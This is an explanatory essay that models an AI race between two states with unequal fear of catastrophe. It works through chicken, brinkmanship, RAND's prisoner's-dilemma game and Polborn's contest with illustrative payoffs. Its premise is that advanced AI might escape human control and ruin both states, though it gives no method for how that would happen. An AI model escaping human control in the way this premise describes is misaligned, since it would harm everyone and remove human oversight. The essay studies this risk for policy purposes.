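# Chicken and brinkmanship models of AI rivalry when one state fears catastrophe less

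## Two states, one shared danger and unequal fear

Chicken and brinkmanship are models from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices. Cold War strategists used them to think about nuclear crises, and researchers now apply related models to rivalry over artificial intelligence. In chicken, each side wants to stand firm while the other yields, but would rather yield than have both stand firm. Brinkmanship means pressing a rival by raising a shared risk of disaster that neither side fully controls. Both ideas seem to fit two states racing to build AI far more capable than people, if that AI might escape human control and ruin both states.

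The two states may not fear that outcome equally. One government may think a loss of control unlikely, or expect to contain the damage, while the other expects ruin. If they race anyway, whether the less worried state gets its way depends a good deal on details such as what happens to the side that backs down. In traffic, the driver who doesn't mind a dent usually gets the lane and the one who swerves is then safe, but a state that drops out of an AI race is still exposed to whatever its rival builds.

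### Payoffs and perceived cost

A game-theoretic model assigns each side a payoff for every outcome, a number that represents how much that side values it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses three outcomes for a state: a safe win; a safe loss, in which the rival wins and keeps its AI under control; and a catastrophe, which is ruinous for everyone. The paper sets the value of a safe win at 1 and measures the harm from a catastrophe, C, on the same scale. C can be far larger than 1, because the collapse of civilisation could be much worse than winning a race is good.

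A state's perceived cost, C, is how bad the leaders who decide for it think an AI catastrophe would be, in units where winning the race safely is worth 1 and conceding it safely is worth 0. State L has the lower perceived cost and State H the higher. In the running example, State L's perceived cost is 2 and State H's is 10, so their payoffs from a catastrophe are −2 and −10. An equal outcome, such as both states pausing, is worth 0.5 to each.

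These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has estimated them, but they are simple enough for a reader to check the calculations by hand. The calculations with unequal fear extend the published models, most of which give both states the same fear. Roussel and colleagues use one C for both states, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) leaves unequal losses from ruin to future research.

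The two states' different fears matter because racing brings a risk of catastrophe rather than a certainty. Both states rank catastrophe below conceding, so both would concede if racing were certain to cause it. Suppose for now that conceding is perfectly safe, and that racing has a 10% chance of catastrophe and otherwise ends in a win. State L's expected payoff from racing, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities, is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7. State H's is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1. State L would therefore race, while State H would rather concede and get 0.

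The online essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also builds its payoffs as lotteries between "Doom" and winning or losing. The worse a state considers doom to be, the lower the probability of doom needed to make racing unattractive. A state might consider doom nine times as bad as winning is good, compared with a world in which nobody builds the technology. That state would rather not build if the probability of doom is above 10% and its rival doesn't build either.

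A state can be less afraid because it thinks catastrophe is less probable or because it thinks catastrophe is less bad, and in these models the two often have the same effect. If the prize is worth 1 and catastrophe brings a loss of C with probability *p*, racing to an otherwise certain win is worth 1 − *p*(1 + C), because a catastrophe also forfeits the prize. A state that puts the loss at 10 and the probability at 3% values the gamble at 0.67. So does a state that puts the loss at 2 and the probability at 11%, and the two would make the same choice. When C is large, the forfeited prize hardly matters, and the gamble's value depends almost entirely on the product of probability and loss. The gap between losses of 2 and 10 can therefore also roughly represent two states that agree on how bad a catastrophe would be but disagree on how likely it is.

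Leaders who fear a catastrophe less because they think it is unlikely can be wrong, since its probability is a matter of fact. But C depends partly on what leaders value, so those who care less about what a catastrophe would destroy have not necessarily made a mistake.

### Do governments' fears differ?

These choices depend on beliefs, whether or not the beliefs are correct. Roussel and colleagues make this point about C. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues more broadly that stability between rivals depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology, whatever its real state.

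In official statements from the autumn of 2026, American leaders sound less worried than Chinese leaders. On September 13 President Trump said that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen" and that "whoever wins AI wins", as Superville and Tang (2026) reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. At a White House summit eleven days later, President Xi Jinping spoke of keeping AI "always under human control", while Trump had posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Chinese regulators first described a loss-of-control scenario in a safety framework of September 2024, and The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces the idea through later rules. The 2025 version of the framework suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for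 extreme situations, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). Yet Beijing has also dismissed American calls to slow down, as Rao (2026) reported in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's speech at the World AI Conference points out that "control" in Chinese policy can mean political control or a preference for domestic technology, though it treats Xi's explicit mention of "loss of control" as new. The two governments do share some concern, and in September they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In the most recent statement, on November 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, but also that American labs needed to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's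 *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Surveys point the other way. In fieldwork from July and August 2025, GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026) found that 40% of Gen Z respondents in the United States called the dangers of AI "very serious", against 13% in China. The question didn't distinguish loss of control from job losses or other dangers. An older survey of elite Chinese students, Jamestown Foundation's *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, did ask about extinction, and misaligned AI ranked last among the possible causes, behind nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and natural disaster. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes doomsday warnings as remote and distinctly Western to many in China, and imagines Beijing responding to a rogue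 AI by shutting it down. But these sources describe public opinion, and no one has measured either government's own estimate of the danger. Speeches are a poor substitute, since a government that hopes to gain from seeming unafraid has a reason to play the danger down, and one that is behind in the race has a reason to call for restraint. The letters here stand for neither country, because the United States looks like State L if judged by speeches alone, while the surveys suggest China.

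### The danger each racer adds

The earlier gamble was based on the assumption that conceding is safe. Dropping that assumption requires two probabilities. Solo risk is the probability of catastrophe when only one state races, and joint risk is the probability when both do. The extra risk, which is joint risk minus solo risk, is the danger a state adds by joining a race its rival is already running.

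Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% if one state races and 15% if both do. If State L is already racing, State H faces a 10% risk even if it stays out. Joining the race adds five percentage points. State H counts that increase as an expected loss of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, while State L, in the same position, would count it as 0.05 × 2 = 0.1.

It is uncertain how much extra risk a real race would add. Miles Brundage, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that fierce competition leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety, which would make a race between two much more dangerous than a lone project. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assumes that the first superintelligent AI can defeat or prevent any later one, so only the winner's AI matters. It therefore uses the same probability of doom for one racer as for two, which sets the extra risk to zero. In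 the discussion under the essay, its author accepts that if a loser's misaligned AI could also cause a catastrophe, the game changes, and pausing becomes the only stable outcome when the probability of doom is high enough.

### Equilibrium and leverage

Modelers predict what the two states will do by finding an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing its own alone. Roussel and colleagues illustrate this with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would each rather be together than at their favourite. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, because each friend would be worse off leaving alone. The definition doesn't determine which shop they end up in. Some race games likewise have one equilibrium in which State L wins and another in which State H wins. Showing that lower fear helps in such a game requires explaining why the players would reach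 the equilibrium State L prefers, as well as identifying the equilibria.

"Getting its way" here means having leverage, which is what a state gains from being less afraid. There are three reasonable ways to measure it. The simplest is how often the rival yields. If the states bargain instead of racing to the end, the natural measure is State L's share of the settlement. If the prize is worth 1, a share of 0.6 is 0.1 better than an even split. The third measure compares State L's payoff with what it would get if both paused, which is 0.5 in the running example.

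These measures can give very different results for the same contest. Suppose State H always yields and State L races alone, with the solo risk still at 10%. State L then has the most leverage possible, if leverage is measured by how often the rival yields. By its own estimate of how bad a catastrophe would be, State L's expected payoff is the 0.7 worked out earlier, which is 0.2 more than if both had paused. State H still carries the risk, so it expects 0.9 × 0 − 0.1 × 10 = −1, which is 1.5 less than if both had paused.

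Now suppose State H's estimate is right, and State L would also lose 10 in a catastrophe. State H behaves as before and State L still wins the contest of wills, but racing is now worth −0.1 to State L, 0.6 less than the mutual pause it gave up.

Which figure to use depends on why State L fears catastrophe less. If its leaders understand the danger but care less about what would be lost, the gain of 0.2 is real by their own values. If they have misjudged how bad a catastrophe would be, the gain is illusory, though their misjudgment may still make State H give way. With a solo risk of 10%, State L breaks even with a mutual pause when the true loss from a catastrophe is 4, since 0.9 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5. If the loss is greater, State L would have done better with a mutual pause, even if State H always yields.

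## One-shot chicken with unequal costs

The simplest model of the contest is a game like chicken, in which each state chooses once between racing and pausing without knowing the other's choice. Bertrand Russell compared the nuclear arms race to chicken, the teenage driving dare, in the 1950s. According to O'Neill's *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War* (1990), Anatol Rapoport was the first to write the game as a table of payoffs, in 1965. Both men were peace activists, and O'Neill found almost no cases in which nuclear strategists had derived their advice from games like this one.

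In chicken, each driver ranks the outcomes from best to worst as going straight while the other swerves, both swerving, swerving alone, and crashing. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* points out that the prisoner's dilemma has the same ranking with the last two outcomes reversed, so each side would rather fight than back down alone.

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for AI models, treats chicken as the game of brinkmanship and includes 379 scenarios based on it. It leaves out asymmetric games, in which the two players face different payoffs, because differences between the players' roles would make the results harder to interpret. This section is about that asymmetry, so the calculations below apply textbook methods to the running example, with perceived costs of 2 for State L and 10 for State H.

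### Two equilibria, and no way to choose

Suppose a lone racer runs no risk of catastrophe and two racers run a 30% risk. If both race and escape catastrophe, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 0.5. Mutual racing is then worth 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 2 = −0.25 to State L and 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.65 to State H. The table gives State L's payoff first in each cell.

| | State H pauses | State H races |
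|---|---|---|
| **State L pauses** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 1 |
| **State L races** | 1, 0 | −0.25, −2.65 |

If State L races, State H gets 0 by pausing and −2.65 by racing, so it pauses. State L then gets 1 and has no reason to stop racing, so this is an equilibrium, and the one State L prefers. If State H races, State L gets 0 by pausing and −0.25 by racing, so it pauses and State H gets 1. This is also an equilibrium. Both pausing is not an equilibrium, because either state could raise its payoff from 0.5 to 1 by racing.

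State H would lose more than ten times as much as State L in a mutual race, but this doesn't affect either equilibrium, because both depend only on how each state ranks the outcomes. A loss of 0.25 is enough to make State L back down from a rival that is certain to race, and both equilibria would remain even if State H's perceived cost rose from 10 to 1,000. In *Game Theory and Other Modeling Approaches*, a survey of game theory in international relations, Zagare and Slantchev use a chicken table that contains only rankings to reach the same conclusion, that rationality alone doesn't determine whether a player should stand firm or give way.

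### The equilibrium in which State H races more

Chicken has one more equilibrium, in which a player does worse if it fears catastrophe less. Both players use mixed strategies, meaning that they choose between their options with fixed probabilities. A player will only do this if both options are worth the same to it, since otherwise it would pick the better one.

Let *x* be the probability that State L races. State H's expected payoff is 0.5(1 − *x*) if it pauses and (1 − *x*) − 2.65*x* if it races. These are equal when 0.5(1 − *x*) = 2.65*x*, which gives *x* = 0.5/3.15, or about 16%. The same calculation for State L, with 0.25 in place of 2.65, gives the probability that State H races as 0.5/0.75, or about 67%.

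State H, which fears catastrophe more, races about four times as often as State L. State H wins unopposed 56% of the time and State L 5% of the time. Both race 11% of the time, and the overall chance of catastrophe is 3%. State H's expected payoff is 0.42 and State L's is 0.17, compared with the 0.5 State L would get from a mutual pause.

This happens because each player's odds of racing depend on its opponent's payoffs, a property that *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) calls "curious and well-known". State H has so much to lose from a mutual race that it will consider racing only if State L races rarely. State L has little to lose, so it will consider pausing only if State H races often. If State H's perceived cost doubled to 20, State H would still race 67% of the time, but State L's odds of racing would fall to 8%.

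States do not have to roll dice to play the mixed equilibrium. John Harsanyi showed in 1973 that each state may know exactly what it will do, while small differences in its motives that the rival can't see make it look random from outside. It is still hard to believe that governments would behave this way, because the odds have to be exactly right and nothing holds them there. If State H comes to think that State L will race 20% of the time instead of 16%, its best choice is to pause for certain. State L's best reply is to race for certain, which produces the equilibrium State L prefers. A small error in the other direction leads to the equilibrium State H prefers. *Empathy in Bimatrix Games* (2017) describes this as a general feature of games like chicken, where the equilibria in which one side yields are stable and the mixed one is unstable.

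*Sampling dynamics and stable mixing in hawk-dove games* (2021) describes an exception. It shows that mixing can be stable in hawk-dove, the biologists' name for chicken, when players judge their options from a few trials. That result concerns large populations whose members play repeatedly, whereas two governments facing a single race have no earlier rounds to sample.

Experiments give a stronger reason for doubt. In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone benefits if at least one player makes a sacrifice, and everyone loses out if nobody does. The two-player version is close to chicken, with volunteering in place of yielding. When one player gives up less by volunteering than the other, that player volunteers less often in the mixed equilibrium. *Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* reports that laboratory experiments by Diekmann in 1993 and by Healy and Pate in 2009 found the reverse, with players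 who gave up less volunteering more. State H corresponds to the player who gives up less, because what it loses by yielding is small next to the disaster it avoids.

People also respond to their own payoffs in matching pennies, a simpler game in which one player wins if two choices match and the other wins if they differ. *Revisiting the Asymmetric Matching Pennies Contradiction in China* describes Goeree and Holt's test of the game on 50 people. With equal prizes, players split their choices about evenly, as theory predicts. When the experimenters raised one player's prize for a particular option, 96% of the people in that role chose it. The theory predicted no change in their choices, because their opponents' payoffs hadn't changed. The prizes were measured in cents, and matching pennies has no equilibrium in which one side reliably yields, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a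 race between states. But if states responded to their own payoffs as people did in both experiments, State H would race less than State L in the AI game.

*Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) also reviews work on players who, like people, weigh losses more heavily than gains and misjudge small probabilities. Mixed equilibria can shift a good deal under these biases, though equilibria without mixing often survive. The 16% and 67% are therefore poor forecasts, but they show that a lower perceived cost doesn't guarantee an advantage in chicken, even if both sides are perfectly rational and know each other's payoffs. A similar reversal appears in games in which two sides race over time until one gives up.

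### Risk dominance

The same two percentages can be read as favouring State L, which does better by racing as long as it thinks State H is less than 67% likely to race. State H does better by racing only if it thinks State L is less than 16% likely to race. If neither knows what the other will do and each assumes even odds, State L races and State H pauses.

In 1988, Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten turned this intuition into risk dominance, a rule for choosing between equilibria. For each equilibrium, the rule calculates what each player would lose by being the only one to switch, then multiplies the two losses. The equilibrium with the larger product is the safer one to expect, because deviating from it by mistake leads to larger losses.

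Risk dominance selects the equilibrium with the larger product of the two states' losses from deviating alone. When State L races and State H pauses, State L would lose 0.5 by pausing and State H would lose 2.65 by racing, which gives a product of 1.325. When State H races and State L pauses, State L would lose 0.25 by racing and State H would lose 0.5 by pausing, which gives a product of 0.125. Risk dominance therefore favors the first equilibrium, in which State L wins, by a factor of 10.6. The mixed equilibrium favors State H by the same factor, since State H wins unopposed 10.6 times as often as State L.

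Of the two, risk dominance fits laboratory results better. *Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* uses it to explain why players with lower costs volunteer more often, an explanation Diekmann had suggested in a footnote without a complete proof.

Still, the rule seems too decisive, because it picks the less fearful state however small the gap. The same 0.5 appears in both products, so in this game the rule compares only what the two states would lose in a mutual race. If State L's perceived cost were 9.9 and State H's were 10, the products would be 1.325 and 1.31, and State L would still be the predicted winner. But the intuition behind the rule would no longer hold. Each state would want to race only if it put the chance of the other racing at about 16% or less, so at even odds both would pause. Neither government could know its rival's fear to within 1%, and it probably couldn't know its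 own that precisely either.

Other ways of choosing between equilibria don't always favour the same player. *An evolutionary analysis of the volunteer's dilemma* models players who keep revising their choices and sometimes make mistakes. In the long run, the player who volunteers need not be the one with the lowest cost. Thomas Schelling proposed that players settle on whatever outcome stands out to both of them, a "focal point". A known difference in fear could create one. Identical players struggle to agree silently on who should step forward, as *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement* notes, and a visible difference between them gives them a way to choose. But a lead in computing power, or a history of one state deferring to the other, could also create a focal point. Zagare and Slantchev report the standard objection that what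 counts as a focal point depends on the observer. State L can rely on its lower fear as a focal point only if both governments see it and both think it is the difference that matters.

### Moving first and committing

Real states communicate and respond to each other's moves in a crisis, whereas the table has them choose simultaneously and in silence. Zagare and Slantchev consider this the main weakness of such tables. When moves are visible, either state gains an advantage by moving first. If State L starts racing before State H has decided, and State H can see it, State H's best response is to pause, so State L wins regardless of risk dominance. If State H starts racing first instead, State L pauses to avoid losing 0.25.

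State H might try to deter State L by threatening to race regardless. Zagare, in *Game Theory*, shows how to test such a threat by working backwards from the last decision. Once State L has started, carrying out the threat would give State H −2.65 instead of 0. A rational State H wouldn't do it, so a State L that knows this can ignore the threat. State L's threat to race regardless fails the same test, though by a much smaller margin, since State L would give up only 0.25 by carrying it out.

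A player can get around this problem by making it impossible for itself to back down. Schelling (1980) made such commitments a central theme of *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. The strategist Herman Kahn's example was a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window in full view of the other car. The danger is that the other driver may not be looking, or may have just done the same thing.

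Lower fear helps State L here, and this result doesn't depend on a rule for choosing between equilibria. Suppose that a commitment fails with probability *e*, in which case both states race. Committing is then worth 1 − 1.25*e* to State L and 1 − 3.65*e* to State H. A mutual pause is worth 0.5, so State L gains from committing if the chance of failure is below 40%, while State H gains only if it is below about 14%. Between those thresholds, State L would take the gamble and State H wouldn't. State L's gamble could also start a mutual race by accident.

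It is less clear how a government in an AI race could commit itself irreversibly, as a driver does by throwing away the steering wheel. Its rival might see it announce a programme, spend heavily and start training a model, but the government could still cancel the programme the following month. A rival that understands this may wait for the government to back down. *Perfect Deterrence Theory* makes the related complaint that nuclear strategy based on chicken needs the players to be rational when they are being deterred and irrational when they threaten mutual destruction. According to Zagare and Slantchev, some game theorists attacked all the advice about seizing the initiative and giving up control as an abuse of their methods, and later studies have questioned its empirical basis.

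### When State L would race anyway

State L doesn't need a commitment if it fears catastrophe little enough. Mutual racing is worth 0.35 − 0.3*C* to a state with perceived cost *C*. This is more than the 0 it gets by yielding if *C* is below about 1.17. If State L's perceived cost is 1 instead of 2, for example, a mutual race is worth 0.05 to it. Racing is then its dominant strategy, meaning its best option whatever State H does, because it gets 1 instead of 0.5 if State H pauses and 0.05 instead of 0 if State H races.

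If State L fears catastrophe so little that it prefers a mutual race to conceding, State H can work out that State L will race, and its best response is to pause. The only remaining equilibrium is the one in which State H yields, because the mixed equilibrium and the one in which State L yields have disappeared. This is the clearest case in which lower fear makes a rival give way, but it doesn't arise merely because State L is less afraid than State H.

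As State L's perceived cost falls towards 1.17, State H races more often in the mixed equilibrium. At a cost of 1.2 it races 98% of the time, but just below 1.17 it doesn't race at all. This abrupt drop is another reason to distrust the mixed equilibrium. O'Neill observes that credibility in simple games like this one is all or nothing, because a threat works if carrying it out is in the threatener's interest and fails otherwise.

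The political scientists Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing used two-by-two games in 1977 to analyse sixteen historical situations, and let the two sides rank the outcomes differently. In the game they named "called bluff", one side has the preferences of the prisoner's dilemma and would rather fight than concede, while the other has those of chicken. A State L with a perceived cost of 1 and a State H with a cost of 10 fit this description exactly, and State H, which has the chicken preferences, should yield. O'Neill thinks that many of Snyder and Diesing's cases make more sense as a sequence of moves than as a table. The difference hardly matters for "called bluff", because State L races and State H pauses whether State L moves first, second or at the same time.

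The figure of 1.17 applies only when the joint risk is 30%. If the joint risk is *p* and yielding is still safe, a state prefers a mutual race to conceding when its perceived cost is below 0.5(1 − *p*)/*p*. State L, with its original cost of 2, meets this condition when the joint risk is below 20%, and State H meets it when the risk is below about 4.8%. Below 4.8%, both states race whatever the other does, so State L's lower fear gives it no advantage. Between 4.8% and 20%, State L races and State H has to yield. Above 20%, the game is chicken and either state might win.

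State L's position is therefore strongest when a mutual race is moderately dangerous. If new evidence raised both governments' estimate of the joint risk from 15% to 30%, State H would fear a race even more, but State L would no longer be sure to win, because it too would now back down against a rival determined to race.

### When yielding isn't safe

So far a state that yields has escaped all danger. Adding a solo risk changes its choice.

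When its rival is already racing, a state that stays out expects −solo risk × *C*. If it joins, it expects 0.5 × (1 − joint risk) − joint risk × *C*. Yielding is better when

extra risk × *C* > 0.5 × (1 − joint risk).

The left side is the additional harm the state expects from joining the race, and the right side is its chance of winning if it joins. The total danger matters much less than the part the state would add. If a second racer adds no danger, the left side is zero and no amount of fear can make a state yield. This is how the catastrophe term cancels in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*.

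With the joint risk at 30%, the right side is 0.35. State H yields if joining would add more than 3.5 percentage points of risk, and State L yields if it would add more than 17.5. If the solo risk is 28%, joining adds only two points, which State H counts as a loss of 0.2. State H expects −2.8 if it stays out and −2.65 if it joins, so it joins. It still regards catastrophe as five times as bad as State L does, but staying out would do little to reduce the risk.

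Solo risk also affects whether a state wants to start racing. Racing alone is worth 1 − solo risk × (1 + *C*), which is better than a mutual pause only if solo risk is below about 16.7% for State L or 4.5% for State H. With joint risk still at 30%, combining these limits with the yielding condition gives four ranges of solo risk.

| Solo risk | What State L does | What State H does | Equilibrium |
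|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4.5% | Races if State H pauses, pauses if it races | Races if State L pauses, pauses if it races | Chicken: either state may yield |
| 4.5% to 16.7% | Races if State H pauses | Always pauses | State L races, State H pauses |
| 16.7% to 26.5% | Pauses if State H pauses | Always pauses | Both pause |
| Above 26.5% | Pauses if State H pauses, races if it races | Pauses if State L pauses, races if it races | Both pause or both race |

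A moderate solo risk helps State L. At 10%, State H never races, and State L can race without worrying that State H will move first. State L then gets 0.7 and State H gets −1, as worked out earlier. At 20%, State H still won't race, but State L expects only 0.4 from racing alone and prefers the 0.5 from a mutual pause. State H is equally willing to yield in both cases, so the change comes from State L's preference.

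At 28%, the game resembles what Roussel and colleagues call a trust game, in which both states would like a mutual pause but each fears pausing while the other races to a risky victory. Harsanyi and Selten's rule favours the mutual pause, whose product is about 0.88, compared with 0.05 for the mutual race. A mutual pause is worth 3.15 more than a mutual race to State H and 0.75 more to State L. But State H will still race if it becomes convinced that State L is racing.

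## AI race games in which yielding buys no safety

With a solo risk of 28%, State H would join a race it dreaded, because staying out reduced its risk by only two percentage points. Several recent models of the AI race assume that a second racer adds no danger at all. In the moratorium game of Roussel and colleagues, a high enough perceived cost makes pausing rational, but in the games below, dropping out doesn't make catastrophe any less likely, so fear gives a state no reason to yield. State L then gains nothing from being less afraid, and it often ends up worse off than it would under a mutual pause.

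### RAND's game

The simplest of these models is in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper from RAND, an American policy research organisation. Two countries each choose once between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Both want artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Exactly one country develops AGI first and receives A. The other receives B, a smaller amount that reflects the benefits of adopting the first country's technology.

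If both countries choose the same strategy, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country comes first with probability *x*, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c*, which covers loss of control, misuse and the danger of war between great powers. The game is symmetric, so the table gives only Country 1's expected payoff.

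| | If Country 2 holds back | If Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 holds back** | (A + B)/2 | *x*A + (1 − *x*)B − *c* |
| **Country 1 accelerates** | (1 − *x*)A + *x*B − *c* | (A + B)/2 − *c* |

If Country 2 accelerates, Country 1 suffers *c* whatever it does, so accelerating is better for it by (0.5 − *x*)(A − B), which is always positive. If Country 2 holds back, Country 1 gains the same amount by accelerating but brings *c* on itself. When the gain is larger than *c*, each country accelerates whatever the other does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When *c* is larger, there are two equilibria, one in which both accelerate and a better one in which neither does.

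Abraham and colleagues give both countries the same payoffs and the same view of the risks, leaving differing perceptions to later work. To extend their game to unequal fear, let A be 10, B be 2 and *x* be 0.25, so that accelerating against a cautious rival gains 2. State L puts the cost at 1 and State H puts it at 5. (If coming first is worth 1 and coming second 0, these are the running example's perceived costs of 2 and 10, multiplied by a 6.25% chance of catastrophe.) State L's payoff comes first in each cell.

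| | State H: baseline | State H: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **State L: baseline** | 6, 6 | 3, 3 |
| **State L: accelerated** | 7, −1 | 5, 1 |

State L does better by accelerating whatever State H does. State H would stay at the baseline if State L did, but since State L accelerates, State H gets −1 by staying at the baseline and 1 by accelerating, so it accelerates too. State L ends up with 5 and State H with 1, though each would have received 6 if both had stayed at the baseline.

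In the game that Snyder and Diesing named "called bluff", the side willing to fight wins because its rival has the preferences of chicken and backs down. State L is just as willing to fight here, but its rival prefers a mutual race to conceding. State L would even benefit from a little more fear, because if it put the cost at 3 instead of 1, mutual restraint would be an equilibrium and both states could each get 6.

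In chicken, State L gained by committing to race, but in this game it gains by visibly committing to the baseline. State H's best reply is then the baseline as well, and State L gets 6 instead of 5. State H can't bring about restraint in the same way, because if it committed to the baseline, State L would accelerate and leave it with −1.

Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic for AGI. They say it would require the slower country to be the more likely winner, plus either a bigger prize for coming second or a negative *c*. The payoffs imply stricter conditions. In chicken, a country must prefer the baseline when its rival accelerates, which requires (0.5 − *x*)(A − B) to be negative. It must also prefer to accelerate when its rival doesn't, which requires *c* to be even lower. Reckless development would therefore have to benefit both countries, which few people would defend. But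 chicken looks this implausible only because one country accelerating is enough to impose *c* in full on both. A country that holds back in RAND's game still bears *c*, whereas a driver who swerves in chicken avoids the crash.

### Adding time to RAND's game

Abraham and colleagues also model a race with many rounds. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability *p*, and the countries collect interim returns from ordinary progress. If each country sticks to one strategy throughout, *c* still cancels for a country whose rival accelerates. That country might stay at the baseline for the better interim returns, but not out of fear of catastrophe.

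The result changes if the states can react to each other. Suppose both stay at the baseline until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. Using the payoffs above, and assuming for simplicity that interim returns are the same whatever the states do, State L gets 6 by holding back. If it accelerates and AGI arrives in that round, it gets 7. If AGI doesn't arrive, which has probability *p*, State H also accelerates and State L can expect 5. Accelerating is worth 7(1 − *p*) + 5*p*, which is less than 6 if *p* is above one half. So State L holds back as long as AGI will probably not arrive before State H can respond.

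State L holds back because it expects State H to race in response. That threat is credible because racing would add nothing to the danger State H already faces, whereas in chicken the same threat would be a bluff. But State H has to notice that State L has accelerated, and Abraham and colleagues stress that punishment works only if countries can detect cheating.

### A threshold in the probability of doom

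RAND's *c* combines how likely a catastrophe is with how bad it would be. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, which appeared on the LessWrong forum in August 2026, separates the two. Winning is worth W, losing costs W, and a world in which nobody builds the technology is worth 0. Doom, with probability *q*, is worth some much larger negative amount. A state that builds alone expects (1 − *q*)W minus *q* times the harm from doom. If doom is *k* times as bad as winning is good, building alone is worse than a mutual pause when

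*q* > 1/(1 + *k*).

The threshold is 1% for a state that considers doom 99 times as bad as winning is good. It rises to 50% only if doom is just as bad as winning is good. The author uses this point to answer the claim that deterrence fails unless doom is far more likely than not. A state's dread of losing doesn't affect the threshold, because a state can't lose if it builds alone or if both sides pause.

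The threshold applies only to starting a race. If a rival is already building, a state that stays out faces either doom or defeat, while a state that joins faces either doom or an even chance of victory, with the same *q* in both cases. Joining is therefore better unless doom is certain.

The post uses one set of payoffs for both sides, but its model easily allows different thresholds. If a mutual pause is worth 0.5, as in the running example, the thresholds are the same as the limits found earlier for racing alone, 16.7% for State L and 4.5% for State H.

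Between the two thresholds, State L starts a race and State H joins it. At a 10% risk, State L expects 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.25, half its payoff from a mutual pause, and State H expects −0.55. In the earlier game, where the solo risk was also 10% but the joint risk was 30%, State H stayed out and State L expected 0.7. The states' fears are the same in both games, but without the extra danger from a second racer, State L does 0.25 worse than under a mutual pause instead of 0.2 better.

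The post's hopeful main conclusion is that above the threshold, a treaty not to build is stable if each side can be sure the other will keep it. When the two states' fears are unequal, the probability of doom must exceed State L's threshold for the treaty to be stable, however worried State H is. The author reports that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and Elon Musk have given probabilities of 10% or more. In the running example, a probability of 10% would be enough for State H but not for State L.

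### Polborn's contest

Governments can choose how much care to take, not just between two fixed strategies, and Polborn (2025) makes this the central choice in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. His opening example is the fear among American physicists in 1942 that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, at first thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to take that chance. He later settled on a limit of about three in a million, and the project went ahead when the calculated risk came out slightly lower. Polborn calls that kind of precision "pure fantasy", because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right model.

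In his game, each player *i* chooses a level *x*ᵢ, and a higher level means looser restrictions on its technology. Somewhere on the scale is a danger threshold that nobody knows. If any player reaches it, everyone suffers the catastrophe. F(*x*) is the probability that the threshold is no higher than *x*. If there is no catastrophe, the players compete for a prize, and looser restrictions make a player stronger. Player *i*'s expected payoff is

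Uᵢ = [1 − F(*x*max)] × [*x*ᵢ^α / Σ *x*ⱼ^α] × πᵢ − F(*x*max).

*x*max is the loosest level any player chooses, and the second bracket is player *i*'s chance of winning if everyone survives. The exponent α measures how much strength matters. When α is near zero the contest is close to a lottery, and when it is very large the strongest player almost always wins. Every player's payoff is −1 in a catastrophe and 0 for losing, so πᵢ is the value of the prize divided by the harm from a catastrophe. This ratio, the inverse of perceived cost, is 0.5 for State L and 0.1 for State H.

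A player with tighter restrictions than its rival can loosen them a little and improve its chance of winning without changing the risk of catastrophe, which depends only on the loosest player. So the cautious player keeps loosening until it matches its rival, and in every pure-strategy equilibrium all players choose the same level of restriction. This holds however much they fear catastrophe, as long as they value winning at all.

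The level itself depends on whether anyone wants to go beyond it, and the first to want to is the player with the highest π. For *N* players at a shared level short of the maximum, equilibrium requires that

[(*N* − 1)/*N*²] × απ/(1 + π/*N*) ≤ ε,

where π belongs to the boldest player. The right side, ε, is the percentage fall in everyone's chance of survival when that level rises by 1%. The left side reflects what the boldest player would gain by pulling ahead. No other player's fear appears anywhere in the condition, so the least cautious player alone fixes the level of safety for everyone.

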